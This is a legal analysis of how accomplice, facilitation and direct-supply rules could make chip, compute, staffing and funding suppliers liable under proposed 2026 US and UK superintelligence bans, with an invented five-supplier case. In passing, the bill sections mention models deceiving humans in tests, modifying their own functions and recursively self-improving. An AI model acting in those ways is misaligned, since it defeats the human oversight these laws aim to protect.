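# Criminal liability of those who supply compute, chips, staff and money to banned superintelligence projects

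## How criminal law reaches people who supply a crime

Criminal law punishes people who help with a crime as well as those who commit it. The driver who waits outside the bank can go to prison for the robbery, and so can the guard who left the side door unlocked. Courts developed most of the rules on helpers in cases about crimes such as robbery, burglary and smuggling. In September 2026, legislators in the United States and the United Kingdom introduced bills that would make it a crime to develop artificial superintelligence (ASI), roughly AI that exceeds human cognitive ability across most domains. Such a project needs chips, electricity, engineers and a lot of money, and much of this comes from people who will never write any of the system's code. Whether they would be guilty along with the developer depends on what they did, what they knew and, often, what they wanted.

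As of 19 November 2026, neither Congress nor Parliament had enacted a ban on superintelligence. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the Senate on 23 September 2026, Representative Greg Casar introduced it in the House a day later, and both versions went to committee, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. An Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, gave it long odds in a Republican-controlled Congress. Bills that have not passed lapse when a Congress ends, and Sanders intends to revive this one when the new Congress convenes in January, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. The British bill is a private member's bill from Alex Sobel, a Labour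 MP. Such bills very rarely become law, according to *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*, a news note from the law firm Pinsent Masons. More than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister to back the bill, but the government said it was not the right approach, according to Stan (2026), *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*.

The one partial exception is Bloomington, Indiana, where the city council voted on 4 November 2026 for an ordinance that forbids anyone to distribute or deploy superintelligence there, with fines of up to $2,500 a day. The mayor had not signed it five days later, according to RedState's *Bloomington Drew a Line for Superintelligent AI. Now Try Enforcing It* (2026). Councilmember Dave Rollo, who wrote the ordinance, said the city cannot currently enforce it because experts disagree about where the threshold lies (Indiana Public Media,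 *Mocked city council 'superintelligence' ban aims to spur action elsewhere*, 2026). The ordinance does not cover development, so a firm that rents out chips for a training run faces little risk under it.

No court has applied the law on assisting crime to a ban on superintelligence, so any account of how it applies to an AI supplier is an inference from existing law.

### Principals and accomplices

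The principal is the person or company that commits the offence, which under a ban on developing ASI is the developer. An accomplice is someone who helps or encourages the principal with the state of mind that the law requires. Courts convict an accomplice of the principal's offence, not of a separate crime, so a lookout at a burglary is convicted of burglary.

The old common law sorted participants into principals and accessories, and a court generally could not convict an accessory until it had convicted the principal, so the man who sent a burglar could escape conviction if the burglar died or fled. Parliament removed most of these rules in the Accessories and Abettors Act 1861, and Congress did the same for federal crimes in 1909. Section 2 of Title 18 of the United States Code now makes anyone who aids, abets, counsels, commands, induces or procures a federal offence punishable as a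 principal. It applies to new federal crimes without Congress having to mention it, so a federal ASI ban could reach suppliers even if its text never mentioned them.

The usual justification is that a person who deliberately helps with a crime has made it his own, and that any other rule would favour the organiser who stays at home while others take the risk. But the rule treats very unequal contributions alike. Someone who lends a ladder faces the same maximum sentence as the burglar who climbs it, and the prosecutor need not show that the burglary would have failed without the ladder. Judges can give the helper a lighter sentence, and German law requires a lower sentencing range for someone who only aided.

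An accomplice's guilt derives from the principal's crime, so the prosecutor must prove that somebody committed the offence, though the principal need not have been convicted. This protects suppliers to ASI projects. If the prosecution cannot show that the developer's system fell within the ban's definition, the supplier cannot be an accomplice to developing it, even if the supplier's emails look suspicious.

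### Four states of mind

Most serious crimes require a guilty state of mind as well as an act. The Model Penal Code has the clearest vocabulary for these states of mind, which it divides into four grades. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, published the Code in 1962 as a model statute, and many US states drew on it for their own codes.

Purpose is wanting the result, as when a man drives into his neighbour's fence to knock it down. Knowledge is being practically certain of the result without necessarily wanting it. A woman late for work has knowledge if she drives off aware that this will damage the bicycle someone has chained to her bumper. Recklessness is consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk, as when a driver overtakes on a blind bend, aware that a car may be coming. Negligence is failing to notice such a risk when a reasonable person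 would have noticed it. A father is negligent if he backs out of the drive without looking and it never occurs to him that a child might be behind him.

Courts treat wilful blindness as knowledge. A person is wilfully blind if they believe that something is probably true and deliberately avoid confirming it, like a trader who buys a van-load of phones at a tenth of their price and tells the seller not to say where they came from.

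The meanings of these terms vary somewhat between legal systems and statutes. English law mostly uses "intention" where the Model Penal Code separates purpose from knowledge, and a statute can define a term in its own way. Under the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, which the campaign group ControlAI drafted for Britain, a person can show "reckless disregard" merely by failing to give a risk due consideration. Under the Model Penal Code, that would be negligence.

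A cloud company that rents out chips intends to rent them out, so disputes about a supplier's state of mind are usually about its attitude to the customer's crime. Most suppliers want to be paid and have no wish either way about the crime. Legal systems disagree about whether a seller is an accomplice if it is certain of the customer's crime but does not have the purpose of helping it happen.

### Accomplice liability, facilitation, solicitation and direct supply offences

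A few US states, including New York and Arizona, have an offence of criminal facilitation, partly because of that gap between knowledge and purpose. It covers a person who gives someone the means or opportunity to commit a crime, knowing what that person intends but not necessarily sharing the aim. Solicitation is asking, urging or commanding another person to commit a crime, with the purpose that it be committed. The offence is complete once the request is made, even if the other person refuses. In England, the Serious Crime Act 2007 replaced the equivalent offence, incitement, with offences of encouraging or assisting crime, which also apply even if the main crime never takes place.

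A direct supply offence works differently, because the statute makes the supply itself a crime. A shopkeeper who sells whisky to a fifteen-year-old commits the offence by making the sale, and nobody has to prove that the boy drank it. The supplier is the principal offender, so liability doesn't depend on anyone else's guilt. Both ASI proposals contain something similar. The US bill would bar funding a covered system as well as developing one, as Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) pointed out, and ControlAI's draft makes it an offence to facilitate development.

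| Route | Who is charged | State of mind | Must the main crime happen? | Typical penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accomplice liability | The helper, with the principal's own offence | Purpose under the Model Penal Code; knowledge is enough in some places | Yes | Same maximum as the principal |
| Criminal facilitation | The helper, with a separate and lesser offence | Knowledge; in New York, a belief that the crime is probable | Yes | Well below that for the main crime; often a misdemeanour |
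| Solicitation | The person who asks for the crime | Purpose | No | Often lower than for the main crime; the same grade for most crimes under the Model Penal Code |
| Direct supply offence | The supplier, as principal | Whatever the statute sets, sometimes recklessness or less | Usually not | Whatever the statute sets, from a fine to decades in prison |

A prosecutor can bring more than one of these charges on the same facts, and may add conspiracy, the crime of agreeing with others to commit an offence, if the supplier joined in the plan. The defendant will often be a company. Under US federal law, a company is liable for crimes its employees commit in the course of their work and at least partly for its benefit. A company cannot go to prison, so legislators look for other sanctions. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, proposes a "corporate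 death penalty".

### Who supplies a frontier AI project

Frontier AI projects, which train the largest and most capable models, buy most of what they use. Their suppliers vary widely in how much of the project's work they can see, and this largely determines which states of mind a prosecutor might be able to prove.

The chip designer, at the far end of the supply chain, knows its large direct buyers and their orders but often not who will finally use a given chip. The foundry, which makes the chips, sees the designer's blueprints and order volumes but almost nothing about the AI developers downstream. A reseller sees a name, a delivery address, a quantity and whatever the buyer wrote about the intended use.

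A data-centre operator that provides only the building, power and cooling can see how much electricity a tenant uses and who enters, but not what the computers are calculating. A cloud provider, which rents out its own machines, can see more, including who pays, how many chips work together, for how long, and how much data passes between them. Its contracts usually restrict it from looking at the customer's code and data.

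Then come the people. A contractor sees the slice of the work that the developer has handed over, which for a data-labelling firm, whose staff write and grade example answers for a model to learn from, can reveal a good deal about what the model is meant to do. A recruiter sees job descriptions and salaries and hears what the hiring manager says about the project. An employee of the developer may know everything or only one component, depending on how tightly the company divides its work. (An engineer who trains the system is hardly a supplier at all, and a prosecutor would probably charge her as a principal.)

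Those who provide money mostly see documents. A lender gets accounts, forecasts and a list of the assets that secure the loan. Shareholders' access varies most, from published reports for a small shareholder in a listed company to technical plans for an early investor with a board seat.

### An invented case

The facts below are made up. They assume a fictional US federal statute that makes it a crime to knowingly develop artificial superintelligence and has no clause about suppliers.

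A company tells the public that it makes drug discovery software, but it secretly trains an ASI system on 10,000 rented chips for 90 days, with help from five outsiders. Its founder knows about the ban and intends to break it. The run succeeds, and government evaluators later find that the system meets the statutory definition.

The cloud provider rented out the 10,000 chips at its normal price, on an order form that said "drug simulation". On day 20 one of its engineers noticed that all the chips were working on a single job, in a pattern typical of training one large language model. He wrote to the sales director, mentioned the ban and suggested asking the customer. The director told him to stop looking. In week five the developer asked for faster connections between the chips, and the provider installed them. The provider could also have estimated the size of the run. If each chip can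 perform 10^15 operations a second and achieves 40 per cent of that in practice, the run comes to about 3 × 10^25 operations. That is three times the 10^25 threshold for "advanced" AI in the House bill, according to The Standard. The provider could have concluded from this estimate that the run was very large, but not that the product was ASI.

The chip reseller sold the developer another 400 AI chips for tests in the developer's own offices. The order came through the website at list price, and the buyer had entered "accounting" as the intended use. No accounting department needs 400 AI chips, but the clerk did not think about it and shipped them the same day.

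The data-labelling contractor had 60 people grade the model's answers. In the second month, the developer's head of training told the contractor's owner by phone that the ban covered the system. She believed him. She did not care whether the project succeeded and would have been just as happy with another client, but the account was a good one, so she kept her staff on it at the usual rate.

The recruiter approached six researchers. He told each of them what the system was and that building it was illegal, and he urged them to join because he thought the world needed it. Four accepted and two refused. The developer had promised him a bonus if the run succeeded.

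The investor put $50 million into the project before the run began. Her lawyer had warned her in writing that there was a serious chance the project would breach the ban. She did not ask the founder what he was building, but she messaged him that she wanted him "past human level" before anyone else got there.

On these facts, the recruiter acted with purpose and the contractor with knowledge, while the reseller was at most negligent. The cloud provider and the investor are harder to classify. A jury could find that the provider's sales director was wilfully blind, or merely that he consciously took an unjustified risk. The investor also consciously took a risk, but her message could also be read as asking the founder to commit the crime.

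## Identifying the offence and the act that assisted it

To show that a cloud company was a developer's accomplice, a prosecutor has to identify the developer's offence and an act by the company that assisted it. The American and British proposals define the developer's crime so differently that the same project could be illegal in one country and lawful in the other.

### The American bill

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House, according to Landes in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*. It combines a permanent ban on ASI with a temporary pause on other advanced systems, and a developer could violate either.

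The sponsors' release, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted, defines ASI as a system that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains" or is capable of destroying or disempowering humanity, for example by overthrowing the federal government. Under an earlier summary from Sanders and Casar, a system could qualify if it matched human performance across a broad range of tasks or could easily be modified to do so. The change helps suppliers as well as developers. A model as good as a competent lawyer and a competent programmer might have met the earlier definition, but a prosecutor relying on the first test would now have to prove that it outperforms people in most domains.

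Accounts of the forbidden acts vary. The release mentions developing and deploying, and Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* adds acquiring and distributing. If Congress keeps those two verbs, some suppliers would commit the offence themselves rather than assist it. A cloud company that stores a finished system and sends copies to customers arguably distributes it, so a prosecutor could charge the company as a principal without relying on accomplice law.

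It is also unclear how the bill would treat systems that fall short of ASI but show signs of approaching it. Casar said the bill bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans or to modify their own functions, according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). He also told reporters that it targets recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build more advanced versions of themselves without human input, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. But *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes self-modification as a warning sign for the new regulator to watch for, which is much milder than a ban. Researchers have already observed current models deceiving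 people in tests, so if deception alone made a system illegal, a supplier could be assisting a crime by serving an ordinary AI company.

The pause would start at once, cover systems trained on 10^25 or more operations, and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its staff and rules in place. After that, a company would need a charter to build or sell advanced AI, Stan reported. It would also have to submit its plans before development and get approval before public release, according to Roll Call. A breach of the pause would be much easier to prove than a breach of the ban, because a prosecutor could count operations from a data centre's logs and would need no expert to testify about what the model can do.

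Individuals face up to 20 years in prison. Recklessness is apparently enough for at least some defendants, since Tom's Guide reports that the penalties would apply to certain company decision-makers and unaffiliated individuals who recklessly violate the law. Companies could lose their authorisation to operate and forfeit intellectual property and assets associated with the violation. It is unclear whether those assets would include a cloud provider's own machines.

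Some of the bill's supporters work for the companies it would stop. The Los Angeles Times quoted endorsements from an OpenAI safety researcher and a Google DeepMind software engineer, who said he was not speaking for his employer. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors but wanted "a more measured approach", according to Roll Call. President Trump told the UN General Assembly the day before the launch that his administration would "only encourage superintelligence", Common Dreams reported. Democrats won both chambers in the November midterms, according to Landes, and the sponsors had already asked their party to prioritise the bill if that happened. The bill would still need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, and Trump could veto it.

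### The British draft

Alex Sobel's bill in the House of Commons began as a draft by ControlAI. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) quotes the bill's definition of ASI, which matches the one in the published draft. The draft is therefore probably a good guide to the rest of the bill, though individual clauses may differ.

ControlAI's draft defines an ASI system as an AI system that can cause serious damage to the security of the United Kingdom because it is able to neutralise, circumvent or otherwise defeat the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. General intelligence is not part of this test, so an AI that could only break into military networks might meet it and fail the American test of exceeding humans in most domains. If a system met the American test by doing most office work better than people, a British prosecutor would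 still have to show that it could defeat one of those institutions.

Section 7 contains the main offences. A person commits one by intentionally engaging in activities designed to develop an ASI system or to facilitate its development, and another by engaging in activities with reckless disregard for the risk of doing either. Neither offence requires that an ASI system ever exist. Because facilitating development is part of the offence, the prosecutor can charge a supplier as a principal.

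A cloud provider charged with the intentional offence would reply that it designed its activities to make money. The recklessness offence would be harder to defend against. The prosecutor must show a substantial risk that the provider's activities could facilitate ASI, but the court presumes that risk if the activities are "materially connected with" a material improvement in an "ASI precursor skill". The skills are hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money and developing dangerous technology, in each case without meaningful human control. Renting out the chips on which a model became better at hacking looks like a material connection. The parties would then argue over whether the provider gave the risk due consideration.

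Section 22 goes further by treating an individual who participates in activities that contribute to another person's offence as having committed it too. To escape liability, the individual must show that they did not intend to contribute, could not reasonably have known they were contributing, and took all reasonable steps to avoid it. The draft joins these conditions with "and", so a data-centre technician who had no idea what the machines were doing could still be liable for not having taken all reasonable steps.

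The draft also directly regulates suppliers of any "ASI precursor resource", meaning a measurable and essential input to a process that materially contributes to developing ASI. The home secretary would have to designate compute as one and could add others. Designated providers would have to keep a register of their customers, the amounts supplied and the purposes as far as they knew them. Any provider, designated or not, would have to report to the home secretary if it knew or suspected that someone was using the resource for an offence under the Act. Failing to report would lead to a civil penalty, and falsifying information to conceal it could lead to two years in prison.

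The main offences carry up to life imprisonment for individuals. Companies face a fine of up to £18 million or 10 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, and possibly a further daily fine. On conviction, the court must also order the forfeiture of relevant items used to develop the system, including hardware and computing infrastructure, and must then normally order their destruction. The draft has no exception for hardware that belongs to someone else, so a cloud provider could lose its chips because of a customer's conviction.

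The offences apply only to activities in the United Kingdom, but a person abroad counts as acting there if they direct, control or materially influence what happens there. A court can consider funding decisions and the allocation of compute when deciding whether they do. The offences could therefore cover an American investor in a London laboratory, but probably not a foundry in Taiwan that only made the chips.

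The Commons listed the bill's second reading, its first proper debate, for 13 November 2026, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*. Private members' bills compete for time on a few Fridays each session, and one MP's objection can block a bill the House has not had time to debate. So whether or not MPs reached it that day, the draft is more useful as an example of how a legislator might write a ban than as a forecast of British law.

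### How federal law attaches a supplier to a new crime

Section 2 of Title 18, the federal rule on aiding, covers any "offense against the United States", so it would reach suppliers even if the ban never mentioned them. In *Central Bank of Denver v. First Interstate Bank* (1994), the Supreme Court contrasted this general rule with civil law, where Congress has passed no equivalent. A supplier could therefore go to prison for helping a developer break the ban, but nobody could sue the supplier for that help unless the ban or another statute allowed it.

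There are exceptions, and a supplier's lawyer would look for one. In *Gebardi v. United States* (1932), the Supreme Court considered a statute against transporting women across state lines for immoral purposes. It refused to let prosecutors use conspiracy law to punish a woman who had only consented to travel, because Congress had known that women would often consent and had set no penalty for them. A federal appeals court extended this reasoning to foreign bribery in *United States v. Hoskins* (2018). It held that because Congress had listed the kinds of people the bribery statute covered, prosecutors could not use accomplice liability to reach a foreigner who was not on the list. A federal judge in Chicago declined to follow *Hoskins* the next year.

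The same argument could arise under the American ASI bill. If its prison terms cover only "certain company decisionmakers and unaffiliated individuals", as Tom's Guide puts it, then a sales clerk at a chip reseller seems to fall outside them. Her lawyer would argue that Congress chose to spare junior staff and that prosecutors should not use section 2 to reach them. The prosecutor would answer that *Hoskins* depended heavily on the problem of applying American law to foreigners abroad. I expect most courts would side with the prosecutor unless the final text or the committee reports showed that Congress had meant to leave junior staff out.

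### When the developer falls short

Courts have strictly applied the rule that an accomplice's guilt derives from the principal's offence. In *Thornton v Mitchell* (1940), a bus driver reversed on his conductor's signals and hit two pedestrians. The magistrates acquitted the driver of careless driving, since he had reasonably relied on the signals, but convicted the conductor of aiding him. The High Court quashed the conviction because there was no careless driving for the conductor to have aided.

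A principal's acquittal does not always protect the helper. In *Standefer v. United States* (1980), an oil company executive paid for a tax official's holidays. A jury acquitted the official over some of the payments, but the Supreme Court upheld the executive's conviction for aiding him because the executive's own jury had heard proof that the official committed the offence. A cloud provider could therefore face trial after a jury acquitted the developer, but the provider's jury would have to find that the developer built an ASI system.

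A developer that tries to build superintelligence but produces only a mediocre chatbot has not developed ASI, so the prosecutor would have to charge an attempt. Federal law has no general offence of attempt, so an attempt is a crime only where a statute makes it one. The sponsors' summary of the American bill proposes penalties for anyone who "attempts to violate or circumvent" the ban or the pause. If that wording became law, the attempt would be a federal offence, and section 2 would cover a supplier who helped with it.

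To prove the attempt, the prosecutor would have to show that the developer intended to build a system within the definition and took a substantial step towards it. A 90-day training run would be a substantial step, but a pitch deck would not. Intention is harder to prove because AI companies often talk about superintelligence as a distant ambition, which is weak evidence that they meant a particular run to produce it. Courts generally hold that a person cannot attempt a crime through recklessness, so a merely reckless developer who failed would not be guilty of an attempt, and its suppliers would not be accomplices to a breach of the ban.

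A developer could not defend itself by showing that its method could never have worked. A pickpocket who reaches into an empty pocket is guilty of attempted theft, and courts would probably reason the same way about a training run that was too small. Under the Model Penal Code, however, if the conduct was so unlikely to succeed that neither it nor the defendant was dangerous, the judge can reduce the grade of the offence or, in extreme cases, dismiss the charge. This might help someone who tried to build a superintelligence on a laptop, and it might also help a friend who lent them the laptop.

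The Code is harsher on suppliers in other respects. Under section 2.06, a person who has the purpose of promoting the crime is an accomplice if he "aids or agrees or attempts to aid" the principal. A reseller who ships chips to a banned project with that purpose is an accomplice even if customs officers seize them and the developer commits the crime with other chips. Under section 5.01(3), someone whose conduct is designed to aid a crime, and would have made him an accomplice had it been committed, is guilty of attempting that crime even if the principal never tries to commit it. So the reseller would be guilty of an attempt if the developer lost interest before the chips arrived.

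*People v. Genoa* (1991) shows what happens without such a rule. An undercover officer in Michigan asked a man for $10,000 to finance a cocaine deal and promised him a profit. The man paid, but the officer had never intended to buy any cocaine. Because no drug crime took place, the appeals court upheld the dismissal of the charge of attempted possession with intent to deliver. An investor who funded a fake ASI project run by the FBI could likewise argue that there was no crime to assist.

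New Jersey has enacted a version of section 5.01(3) of the Model Penal Code, but federal law has no general equivalent. The pending American ban is federal, so the section would matter mostly if a state passed its own ban or Congress adopted a similar provision. English law does not recognise an attempt to aid and abet, and relies on the Serious Crime Act 2007 to reach people whose help is never followed by the offence.

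A supplier could still face two other charges if the project failed. One is conspiracy under the general federal statute, which requires only one act to further the agreement, whether or not the plan worked. The other is being an accomplice to the developer's breach of the pause. If the chatbot took more than 10^25 operations to train, the developer has broken the pause however badly the chatbot performs.

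### How little help is enough

Once there is an offence, the prosecutor needs an act of assistance, and courts have accepted very small ones. In *State v. Tally* (1894), four brothers in Alabama set out to kill a man named Ross, and a relative of Ross sent a telegram to warn him. John Tally, a judge and the brothers' brother-in-law, telegraphed the operator at the other end and told him not to let Ross get away. The operator held back the warning, and the brothers killed Ross. The Alabama Supreme Court removed Tally from office because he had made the killing easier by depriving Ross of a chance to escape. It did not matter that the brothers might have killed Ross anyway, or that they did not know about Tally's telegram.

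Even less was enough for a conviction in *Wilcox v Jeffery* (1951). Britain had admitted the American saxophonist Coleman Hawkins on condition that he did not work. Herbert Wilcox, who owned a jazz magazine, met him at the airport, bought a ticket to a concert where he played, and published an enthusiastic article about it. The High Court upheld Wilcox's conviction for aiding and abetting Hawkins's breach of the condition. Hawkins would have played anyway, but Wilcox's presence encouraged him, and the judges noted that Wilcox had not protested.

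Federal law is similar. In *Rosemond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court confirmed that a person can aid a crime by helping with only one part of it. A supplier who provided only the data for a training run, or only its cooling, has therefore done enough to meet the act requirement. The threshold is low because the principal chooses to commit the crime, and nobody can reliably prove what he would have chosen without any one helper. The criminal law scholar Joshua Dressler has proposed a lesser offence for people whose help was trivial.

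Under these cases, an AI supplier would rarely win by arguing that its contribution was small. A contractor who labelled 2 per cent of the training data has helped. Read literally, the cases would also treat the caterer who fed the engineers as having helped. The caterer's state of mind usually protects him, since he does not care what the engineers are building and probably does not know.

### Distance along the supply chain

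A chip may pass from the foundry to the designer, a reseller and a cloud provider before a developer trains anything on it. If a small contribution counts as assistance, the foundry might seem to have assisted the crime as much as the cloud provider did, since the training run could not have happened without chips.

In the English case *R v Jogee* (2016), the UK Supreme Court explained that a helper's conduct can be so distant from the crime in time, place or circumstances that it is not realistic to regard the crime as assisted by it. The court called this a question of fact and degree, which leaves a lot to the jury.

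The closest American authority is *Smith & Wesson v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025). Mexico sued American gun manufacturers, alleging that they had aided illegal sales to traffickers. The suit was civil, but the Supreme Court applied the criminal law of aiding and abetting and unanimously ruled for the manufacturers. Mexico had not identified particular illegal sales that the manufacturers had assisted. The manufacturers also sold to independent distributors, who sold to dealers, and only some of the dealers broke the law. A company that knows some people will misuse its products does not aid that misuse just by failing to police later sales.

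A foundry is in nearly the same position as the gun manufacturers, and arguably a better one. It makes chips to the designer's order, often a year or more before anyone trains on them, and most of them go to lawful users. The designer is one step closer to the developer. A reseller or cloud provider that deals directly with the developer cannot point to an independent middleman.

The number of steps matters less than whether the supplier aimed its help at a particular project. Tally acted through a telegraph operator in another town, and the court readily called that aid because his message concerned one man on one day. If a foundry agreed to rush a batch of custom chips for a developer it knew was building ASI, its help would not be remote just because the designer's name was on the paperwork. And if a cloud provider used a shell company to rent chips to the developer, the extra link would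 look more like evidence of guilt than a defence.

A supplier's remoteness from the offence is hard to separate from its state of mind, and courts can often acquit a distant supplier on either ground. A prosecutor with limited resources would probably start with the companies that have a contract with the developer.

### Continuing after discovery

Many suppliers would begin innocently. A cloud provider signs a contract for drug simulations, and weeks later an engineer works out that the customer is training a banned system. If the provider leaves the machines running, it is unclear whether this is an act of assistance or only a failure to stop.

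Criminal law rarely punishes people for doing nothing. Under the Model Penal Code, failing to prevent a crime makes someone an accomplice only if he had a legal duty to prevent it and wanted it to happen. Parents have such a duty towards their children. In *State v. Walden* (1982), the North Carolina Supreme Court held that a mother could be guilty of assault because she was present while a man beat her son and took no reasonable steps to stop him. A landlord or a phone company ordinarily has no comparable duty to the public.

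The provider's lawyer would rely on *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023). Relatives of a man killed in a terrorist attack in Istanbul sued social media companies for letting Islamic State use their platforms. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim. It treated the companies' inaction as too passive to be aid, and noted that the plaintiffs had identified no duty to cut off customers after learning that they were using the service illegally. The case was a civil one under a terrorism statute, but the Court drew on general principles of aiding and abetting.

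A prosecutor would reply that renting out computers is a continuing act. In *Fagan v Metropolitan Police Commissioner* (1969), a driver stopped his car on a constable's foot, perhaps by accident, and then refused for a while to move it. The court treated leaving the car there as part of a continuing act, which became an assault once he formed a hostile intention. A provider that supplies power, cooling and repairs to 10,000 chips every day seems to do more than Fagan did. *Taamneh* is also easier to distinguish if the provider has set aside a large block of hardware for this developer alone, because the platforms in that case offered the same service to billions of people.

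English courts have gone further where the defendant had the power to stop the offence. In *Tuck v Robson* (1970), a pub landlord called time and turned off the main lights but did not make his customers leave, and they went on drinking after hours. The court upheld his conviction for aiding them. Most cloud contracts let the provider suspend a customer who breaks the law, which is much the same control as a landlord has over his bar. An American court might not accept that the power to stop someone is enough for liability.

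A statute could settle the matter by creating a duty. The British draft creates a duty to report suspicions to the home secretary, but it would be a stretch to read this as a duty to prevent the crime. The draft also defines "action" to include an omission, which seems to cover the silent provider. But the offences in section 7 refer to "activities", which the draft does not define, so a court might decide that the definition of "action" does not apply to them.

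Stopping late may not be enough either. Suppose the provider carries on for ten days after the discovery and then ends the contract. Under the Model Penal Code, an accomplice can escape liability by ending his involvement before the crime and either undoing all the effect of his earlier help or warning the police in time. AI developers save copies of a model during training, so this developer could take its latest copy to another provider and continue, keeping the benefit of those ten days. The provider's safest course would be to switch off the machines and tell the authorities.

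### The five suppliers in the invented case

In the invented case, the founder committed the offence because he knowingly developed a system that met the definition. It is mostly easy to tell whether each supplier assisted, though some of them lack the state of mind to be accomplices.

The cloud provider assisted from the first day, but it was innocent until its engineer raised the alarm on day 20. The provider's lawyer would describe everything after that as a failure to cancel an existing contract. But the provider installed the faster connections in week five, after the warning and at the developer's request, so the prosecutor could build her case on that act and avoid the debate about omissions.

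The chip reseller sent 400 chips, 4 per cent of the number in the main run, and the developer wanted them for tests. Supplying them counts as assistance if the developer used them on the project. If the developer never used them, the reseller gave no help, and the Model Penal Code's rule on attempted aid would not apply because the reseller never had the purpose of helping.

The contractor's 60 graders helped to shape the model's behaviour, which is very direct assistance. She also cannot claim that she merely failed to stop, because she assigned her staff to new work every day after the phone call.

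The recruiter assisted by finding four researchers who joined. The two who refused contributed nothing, so his approaches to them matter only to a charge of solicitation. The investor provided her $50 million before the run, but that is no defence, since most helpers do their part before the crime. Her lawyer might argue that the founder spent it on something lawful, such as a genuine drug discovery product, and the prosecutor would want bank records to rule that out. Her message about getting "past human level" could count as encouragement even if she had invested nothing. The foundry that made the cloud provider's chips is not among the five, and under *Smith & Wesson* it would face little risk of liability.

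If the run had failed and produced an ordinary chatbot, the founder would have committed no offence under the fictional statute, because it has no attempt clause. None of the five could then be an accomplice, including the recruiter, who did everything he could to make the run succeed. The prosecutor could still charge the recruiter with conspiracy, because he had agreed with the founder to staff a project that both knew to be illegal.

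## Choosing between purpose and knowledge

The contractor in the hypothetical case knew about the developer's crime but did not care whether it succeeded. Some courts would convict her as an accomplice and others would acquit her, because they disagree about whether a helper must want the crime to happen or only know about it. American judges have argued over this for about a century, and the Supreme Court has not decided how the rule applies to an indifferent seller.

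### The case for purpose

A man named Peoni sold forged banknotes in the Bronx to Regno, who resold them to Dorsey. All three knew the notes were forged. Police arrested Dorsey in Brooklyn as he tried to pass them, and prosecutors charged Peoni as an accessory to Dorsey's possession, arguing that Peoni knew Regno would probably resell the notes. In *United States v. Peoni* (1938), the federal appeals court in New York rejected this argument in an opinion by Judge Learned Hand and reversed Peoni's conviction.

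Hand reviewed legal definitions of helping with a crime back to the fourteenth century, and none depended on how likely the crime was. In his view, they all required the helper to take part in the venture as something he wished to bring about, and to "seek by his action to make it succeed". Peoni had no interest in the notes once he had Regno's money. Hand also thought the prosecutors' theory would be oppressive, because it would let them put a seller on trial wherever one of his notes turned up, perhaps thousands of miles away.

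The Supreme Court adopted Hand's test in *Nye & Nissen v. United States* (1949), when it upheld the conviction of the president of a food wholesaler that had sent false invoices to the War Department. *2474. Elements Of Aiding And Abetting*, an archived Justice Department guide, lists "specific intent to facilitate" someone else's crime first among the things prosecutors must prove.

*Peoni* helps a direct supplier less than its fame suggests. Hand remarked that Peoni was perhaps an accessory to Regno's crime, but did not decide the point because nobody had charged him with that. A cloud provider that rents chips to a developer is in the same position as Peoni was with Regno. Later courts have nonetheless applied *Peoni*'s test to direct sellers. In *Reading Rosemond*, the law professor Stephen Garvey finds it puzzling that judges treat an opinion as short as *Peoni* as canonical, and suspects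 that Hand's reputation and frequent repetition are part of the reason.

Section 2.06(3) of the Model Penal Code also requires an accomplice to act "with the purpose of promoting or facilitating the commission of the offense". A 1953 draft by the American Law Institute would also have covered anyone who knew that another person was committing or meant to commit a crime and "knowingly, substantially facilitated" it. The Institute's members dropped that clause after Hand argued against it in debate.

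The Code's official commentary gives examples of people this clause would have put at risk, including a landlord who knows the tenant will open a brothel, a telephone company that knows a bookmaker is using its lines, and a farm boy who clears the ground for an illegal still. A cloud provider that knows what its customer is training resembles the telephone company, though it contributes far more to a training run than a telephone line does to a bet.

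### The case for knowledge

Judge John Parker took the opposite view in *Backun v. United States* (1940), a case in a federal appeals court further south. Backun, who lived in New York, had sold silverware, much of it stolen, to a man named Zucker for $1,400, a fraction of its real value. Zucker took it to North Carolina, where police caught him with it in a pawnshop. Taking stolen goods worth $5,000 or more across state lines was a federal crime, and prosecutors charged both men.

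Parker reasoned that a person who gives a felon the means to commit a felony, knowing what they are for, is helping him, whether or not he is paid. Parker thought no court would acquit a man who sold a gun to someone he knew was planning a murder just because he had charged full price. In Parker's view, the seller also goes along with the crime, since he could have refused the sale. Parker limited his argument to felonies, but a federal ASI offence with a 20-year maximum would be a felony, so the contractor would be guilty under his rule.

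But he didn't need the rule to decide the case. Nobody in New York was buying second-hand silver, and Zucker testified that this was why Backun wanted to sell it to him. So the jury had evidence that Backun wanted Zucker to take the silver away, which would have met Hand's test too. The court reversed the conviction anyway, because prosecutors had not proved that the stolen pieces were worth $5,000.

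Judge Richard Posner proposed a compromise in *United States v. Fountain* (1985), a prison murder case. Thomas Silverstein, a prisoner at the federal prison in Marion, Illinois, reached his handcuffed hands into the cell of another prisoner, Randy Gometz. A guard heard the cuffs click open and saw Gometz lift his shirt to show a home-made knife. Silverstein took the knife and killed another guard with it. Gometz argued that the evidence was too weak to convict him of aiding the murder. Posner held that someone who supplies a murder weapon is guilty if he knew what the killer would use it for, and the court upheld Gometz's conviction.

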